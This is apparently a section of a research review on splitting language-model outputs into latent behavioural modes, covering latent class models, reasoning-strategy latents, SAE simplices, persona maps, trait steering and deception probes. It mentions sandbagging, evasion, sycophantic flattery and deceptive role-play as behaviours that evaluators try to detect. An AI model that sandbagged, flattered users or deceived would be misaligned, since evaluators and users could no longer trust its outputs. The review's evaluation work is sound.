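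Researchers have fitted latent class models to AI-generated text. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) records five yes-or-no features of AI-generated descriptions of imaginary people, and assumes that the features are independent within each class. However, its classes are situations in which these people use digital content, not the model's modes of behaviour.

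The study illustrates how few classes a handful of features can support. Five yes-or-no features have 32 possible combinations, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data supply 31 independent numbers. A model with $K$ classes has $6K-1$ unknowns, made up of five probabilities per class and $K-1$ independent shares. Six classes would therefore have 35 unknowns, more than the data can determine. The study mainly compared models with one to four classes, and four is also the most that Kruskal's theorem guarantees for five such features.

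An evaluator could apply the same design to a model's answers, for example by recording whether each reply refuses, hedges, gives a figure, mentions being an AI or recommends a professional. All five features of a reply depend on the same hidden mode, so samples from a single prompt might be enough. The main weakness is the assumption that the features are independent within each mode. If evasive replies usually either hedge or recommend a professional, but rarely do both, a latent class model may split the evasive mode in two.

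*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) places 22 models in a six-dimensional space according to how they describe their own traits. The space comes from crowd ratings of 2,000 fictional characters, so, unlike in unmixing, the archetypes are not extremes of the models' own outputs. The study also found that models' self-descriptions conflict with their known failures. For example, models that flatter users describe themselves as kind. An evaluator can still include self-descriptions in a response profile, but shouldn't use them to name the modes.

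### Splitting a model's answers into strategies

The work closest in aim to unmixing is by Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*. A model can often solve a problem in several ways, and they tried to separate these strategies without labelled examples. They wrote the model's distribution of solutions as

$$p(y\mid x) \approx \int r(z\mid x)\,g(y\mid x,z)\,dz,$$

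where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the written solution and $z$ is a hidden variable that should represent the strategy. The router $r$ gives the probability of each $z$ for a problem, and the generator $g$ writes a solution for a given $z$. These correspond to the shares and the endmembers. But the generator also reads the problem, so its "endmembers" can change from one context to the next.

Altabaa and Lafferty built the router and generator by making small changes to the original model, which already produces the right distribution without $z$. If the generator ignores $z$ and behaves exactly like the original, the equation still holds perfectly, but $z$ means nothing. We therefore can't identify the strategies just by matching the distribution, in the same way that we can't tell from a 60% refusal rate which modes produced it.

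The standard training objective has the same problem. During training, another network $q$ reads the problem and the finished solution and infers $z$. The objective is to minimise the average of

$$-\log g(y\mid x,z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,r(z\mid x)\big),$$

where the second term measures how much the inferred distribution of $z$ differs from the router's, and $\beta$ is normally 1. Suppose the model uses three strategies equally often. If $z$ identifies the strategy, the first term falls by $\log 3$, because the generator no longer has to guess. But the router doesn't know which strategy a particular solution used, so the second term rises by $\log 3$. The total is the same as when the generator ignores $z$, which is also close to where training starts.

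A smaller $\beta$ makes an informative $z$ worthwhile in principle, but in tests on models that started from random weights, the standard objective did poorly at every value tried, from 1 down to 0.01. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore divided the first term by the original model's average loss, so that it measures the fraction of the remaining uncertainty that $z$ removes. Within that term, they also gave more weight to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability.

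The reason for the weighting is easiest to see in the simplest kind of problem they used, adding a short list of numbers. Here are two ways to add 4, 5, 1 and 6:

| Strategy | Written solution |
| --- | --- |
| Left to right | 4+5=9; 9+1=10; 10+6=16 |
| Pairwise | 4+5=9; 1+6=7; 9+7=16 |

If these were the only strategies and were equally common, a well-trained model would predict the first step with certainty. It would then assign equal probability to 9 and 1, and that choice would determine everything after it. All the information about the strategy is in that one number, so a loss that treats every token equally gives the number little weight.

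They tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after training them on six kinds of problem: adding lists, sorting, finding paths on a grid, solving linear equations, converting between number bases and adding three-digit numbers. The training data for each kind used three strategies in equal proportions. To check whether $z$ controlled the strategy, they drew a $z$ for one problem, reused it on another problem of the same kind and recorded how often the two solutions used the same strategy. If $z$ had no effect, we'd expect the strategies to match about a third of the time.

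Both objectives kept the solutions valid, but only the new one gave $z$ a consistent meaning across problems. When Altabaa and Lafferty reversed the weighting to favour unsurprising tokens, consistency fell, which supports their explanation of why the method works.

However, a generator that always used the same strategy for each kind of problem would score perfectly on both validity and consistency. The training objective discourages this, because such a generator would predict the original model's other solutions badly, and the paper's plots show different strategies in different regions of the latent space. Comparing how often the original model and the generator use each strategy would be a more direct check.

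The model reused the same values of $z$ across all six kinds of problem, so one region could mean merge sort in a sorting problem and right-to-left addition in a sum. A linear classifier could therefore identify the strategy from $z$ only if it was also given the kind of problem. Altabaa and Lafferty show that the information in $z$ can't prevent this reuse, because $z$ stays exactly as informative if the labels are permuted separately for every problem. Only a preference for simpler routers and generators can favour labels with a fixed meaning.

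The same could happen with behavioural modes. For example, one value of $z$ could mean evasion on medical questions and sandbagging on mathematics. Unmixing avoids this within a set of contexts by assuming that the endmembers are fixed across them, but the problem returns if an evaluator unmixes each subject separately and then has to match the endmembers across subjects.

Ordinary conversation would also be a much harder test. In the benchmark, the problem and the strategy together determine the entire solution, so almost all the unpredictability in a solution comes from the choice of strategy. In conversation, a token can be hard to predict simply because it is a name or one of several synonyms. Altabaa and Lafferty note that a superficial attribute such as length could carry more information than the strategy and displace it.

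The method needs the model's parameters, so an evaluator with only outputs can't use it directly. The evaluator can still run the reuse test if the system accepts text to continue from. They would take a plan the model wrote for one question, put it before a different question and check whether the same behaviour follows. The plan must not contain anything specific to the first question.

### Simplices in a model's internal activity

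In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for simplices inside Gemma-2-9B. The idea comes from earlier work on small language models trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. That work found that the language models represent the probabilities of the states as a point in a simplex with one corner per state.

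If $b_k$ is the probability of state $k$ and $P_k$ is the distribution of the next symbol in that state, the prediction is $\sum_k b_k P_k$. This is the mixing equation with probabilities of hidden states in place of shares. A simplex inside a model could therefore produce linear mixing in its outputs.

Levinson started from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The one for Gemma had 16,384 features. Levinson grouped features that point in related directions and used AANet to fit simplices with two to seven corners to each candidate group. Levinson then looked for the number of corners after which the fit stopped improving sharply, and excluded groups with two corners because a line segment is no different from a single feature that varies in strength. Thirteen groups remained,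 eleven with three corners and two with four.

On a small model with five known hidden processes, the pipeline found a separate group for each process. The groups explained 31% to 89% of the variance in the true states, with an average of 61%.

For Gemma, the true states are unknown, so Levinson needed another way to tell a real simplex from one that arises by chance. Several features that are each active in a different kind of text can form a triangle even if the model never represents a mixture of them. If the mixture is real, its coordinates should predict the next word better than any single feature in the group. Levinson made this comparison for 50 words per group, using one set of text positions near the corners and another from the interior. As a control, Levinson also grouped the features at random, and three of these groups looked enough like simplices to enter the test.

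Five of the 13 real groups passed on at least one set of positions. The table shows how often the mixture coordinates beat the best single feature:

| Likely meaning of the corners | Near the corners | In the interior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content words, function words, specialised terms | 100% | 100% |
| Simple, formal and complex syntax | 100% | 58% |
| Function words, nouns, predicates | 0% | 100% |
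| Simple, formal third-person and instructional text | 0% | 84% |
| Third, first and second person | 98% | 16% |
| Three random groups | 0% to 22% | 0% |

The caption of the paper's results table reports that one random group passed in the interior, but this is probably a mistake. The table itself gives all three random groups a p-value of 1.00 there, and the abstract, main text and conclusion all report that none passed.

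Even so, five passes among the real groups and none among the random ones is weak evidence that the real groups are better, because there were only three random groups. If passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real, all five passes would still fall among the 13 real groups 29% of the time. Two of the random groups also had about 50 features each, while the real ones had at most 26, so in those two the mixture coordinates had to beat the best of a larger set of features. The p-values for the groups that passed, some below $10^{-15}$, are weaker evidence than they look, because the 50 words in each comparison share the same text positions and aren't independent.

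Passing the test doesn't establish that the model mixes linearly either. A triangle has two independent coordinates, and two numbers can predict better than one without describing a mixture, so a comparison with the best pair of features would be fairer. Levinson also fitted the logarithm of each word's probability as a linear function of the coordinates. In a true mixture, the probabilities are linear in the coordinates but their logarithms are not, so the kind of multiplicative blend that linear unmixing can't handle could pass at least as easily as a true mixture.

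Levinson then pushed the model's internal activity towards each corner and had another model judge whether the text changed as expected. The group for grammatical person had the highest score, 0.419, but the random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, which overlaps with the scores of most of the real groups. Even in the best group, the judge could hardly ever recognise text from the second-person corner, although that corner accounted for 8,258 of the 10,536 examples near a corner. Levinson suggests that it represents a common default instead of a distinct state. An evaluator could similarly mistake a model's most common style of answering for a pure mode.

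None of the corners corresponds to honesty or evasion, so the results don't bear directly on behavioural modes. The controls are easier to transfer. An evaluator could shuffle each measured feature separately among the contexts and fit a simplex to the shuffled data. If it fits about as well as it did to the original data, the original fit means little. The features shouldn't be frequencies that must add up to one, because after shuffling they generally wouldn't. The evaluator could also estimate the shares from some features and check whether they predict another feature in new contexts better than the best one or two raw features do.

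Pipelines like this also depend on the autoencoder finding similar features each time it is retrained, which ordinary sparse autoencoders often fail to do. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) made features in vision models much more stable across training runs by requiring each feature's direction to lie within the convex hull of the data, as in archetypal analysis. Stable features can still be incorrect, since archetypal analysis can return the same wrong endmembers every time.

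### Do a model's roles form a simplex?

Lu and colleagues' role-playing experiment produced the largest map of a model's personas among these studies. They collected 1,200 responses for each of 275 roles by combining five system prompts with the same 240 questions. They kept the responses in which a judge detected the role, then averaged the model's internal activity over those responses. A role could have separate averages for full and partial role-play, so each model had more than 275 averages.

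They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation in two of the models, but Llama needed many more:

| Model | Role averages | Components for 70% of the variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

These figures describe differences between averages. Individual responses vary much more, because averaging removes most of the variation among responses in the same role. Lu and colleagues found that the persona components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' internal activity for responses in ordinary chats. They suggest that much of the rest reflects the content and grammar of the responses.

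Roles in a space with few dimensions also need not form a simplex. If they were spread evenly over a disc, two components would account for all the variation, but the disc has no corners, and the largest triangle inside it covers only 41% of its area. An algorithm that fits three archetypes would still return three roles near the edge, and another three would do equally well. A square has four corners in two dimensions, so a role at its centre has no unique set of shares. Gemma's four components could hold a simplex with five corners, or many other shapes.

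In all three models, the first component runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The components aren't modes, and the two ends of the first could equally be corners of a simplex or opposite sides of a rounded cloud. The default assistant lies near one end, 3% of the way from the most extreme role there to the most extreme role at the other end. On the next nine components, it lies between 27% and 50% of the way from the nearer end.

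This is compatible with the assistant being either a corner, which has to be extreme in only one direction, or one of many points on a flat or curved edge. A researcher could distinguish these cases by fitting a simplex to some of the roles and checking whether it also contains the others, then repeating the fit on a random cloud with the same spread in every direction. Neither test requires new responses from the models.

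The experimental design would work with outputs alone. An evaluator could keep the roles and the shared questions, but replace the internal activity with average text embeddings or judged features. They should also keep the responses in which the model refuses the role. Lu and colleagues discarded these to get a clean average for each role, but unmixing needs mixed contexts, such as a system prompt that produces the role in half the samples and the assistant in the other half.

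### What happens when traits are added

Another line of research treats traits as directions in a model's internal activity. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, prompted a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and subtracted the average activity in the second case from that in the first. They added multiples of the resulting vector to the model's activity while it wrote, and a judge scored the trait from 0 to 100. These are the scores for four of their ten traits:

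| Trait | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added | Vector added twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The dependable trait was already near its maximum, and the self-interested one barely responded, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. In a separate test based on a personality questionnaire, they report correlations above 0.9 between the amount added and the score for most traits, and describe the relationship as strongly linear. But the correlation can be high even when the relationship is clearly curved. The four nervousness scores correlate at 0.95 with the amount added, although they rise by 6, 33 and then 51 points.

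Traits also combined roughly as expected. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found more interference when it tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits at maximum strength. Only 64 pairs combined constructively. In 67 pairs one trait dominated, and in the other 40 both traits weakened. All 40 of these destructive cases were among the 120 pairs in which neither trait came naturally to the model. Additivity therefore seems to depend on the traits and probably also on their strength, since this test used only the strongest setting.

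Adding trait vectors to a model's parameters can cause interference too. *Personality Vector* (2025) merged five such vectors and found that control over the individual traits weakened. The vectors overlapped, with cosine similarities above 0.3, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones. Randomly removing parts of each vector and scaling up the rest reduced the problem.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) prove in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model can express two traits at once if their directions are unrelated or positively related. If the directions oppose each other, at least one trait stays weak however much of the second vector the researcher adds. The proof assumes that a trait's score changes almost linearly with small movements along its direction, so it isn't independent evidence of that linearity.

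Even if traits added perfectly inside the model, its outputs wouldn't necessarily mix linearly. Linear mixing requires each response to come from one mode, but when a researcher adds two trait vectors, both act on every response. If the added vectors passed straight through to the next-word scores, their effects on the probabilities would multiply. Evidence that traits add internally is therefore, if anything, a reason to expect individual responses to blend them.

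An evaluator can check for such blends from outputs alone by counting how often traits occur together, as with trading and denying in Shkolnikov's example. Outgoingness and compassion should often appear in the same reply if both traits act on every reply, but they never do if the model switches between an outgoing mode and a compassionate one.

### Do persona directions transfer to new data?

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) is the most direct test of whether persona directions help to detect unwanted behaviour. Probes trained to detect deception often fail on a new dataset because they learn quirks of their training data. Mahadik and Skapars had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the model's internal activity for each role and found the main directions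 of variation among the averages. The first direction separated the honest roles from the deceptive ones, even though the analysis did not use those labels, and the default assistant fell near the honest group. A similar set of roles worked for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

They then trained probes on ten datasets, five for each behaviour, using only the first three of these directions. For most pairs of datasets, a probe trained on one and tested on the other did better than a probe that used all the internal activity. Some probes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, as we'd expect if the discarded directions included quirks that help only within that dataset. The larger Llama 3-8B gave broadly similar results.

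The evidence is limited. The smallest test set had 22 examples, so even a simple accuracy score on it can have a standard error of 11 percentage points. The comparison also tests whether the directions are useful for classification, which they could be even if there were no simplex or pure mode.

The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and the persona directions reduced this gap. The clusters could be two kinds of sycophancy, but three of the five datasets came from the same benchmark, so differences in how researchers built the data may partly explain the split. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters reflect real persona states or the way they constructed the directions.

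An evaluator who unmixes outputs faces the same uncertainty. They could test whether the choice of roles created the modes by repeating the analysis with different roles designed to bring out the same behaviour.
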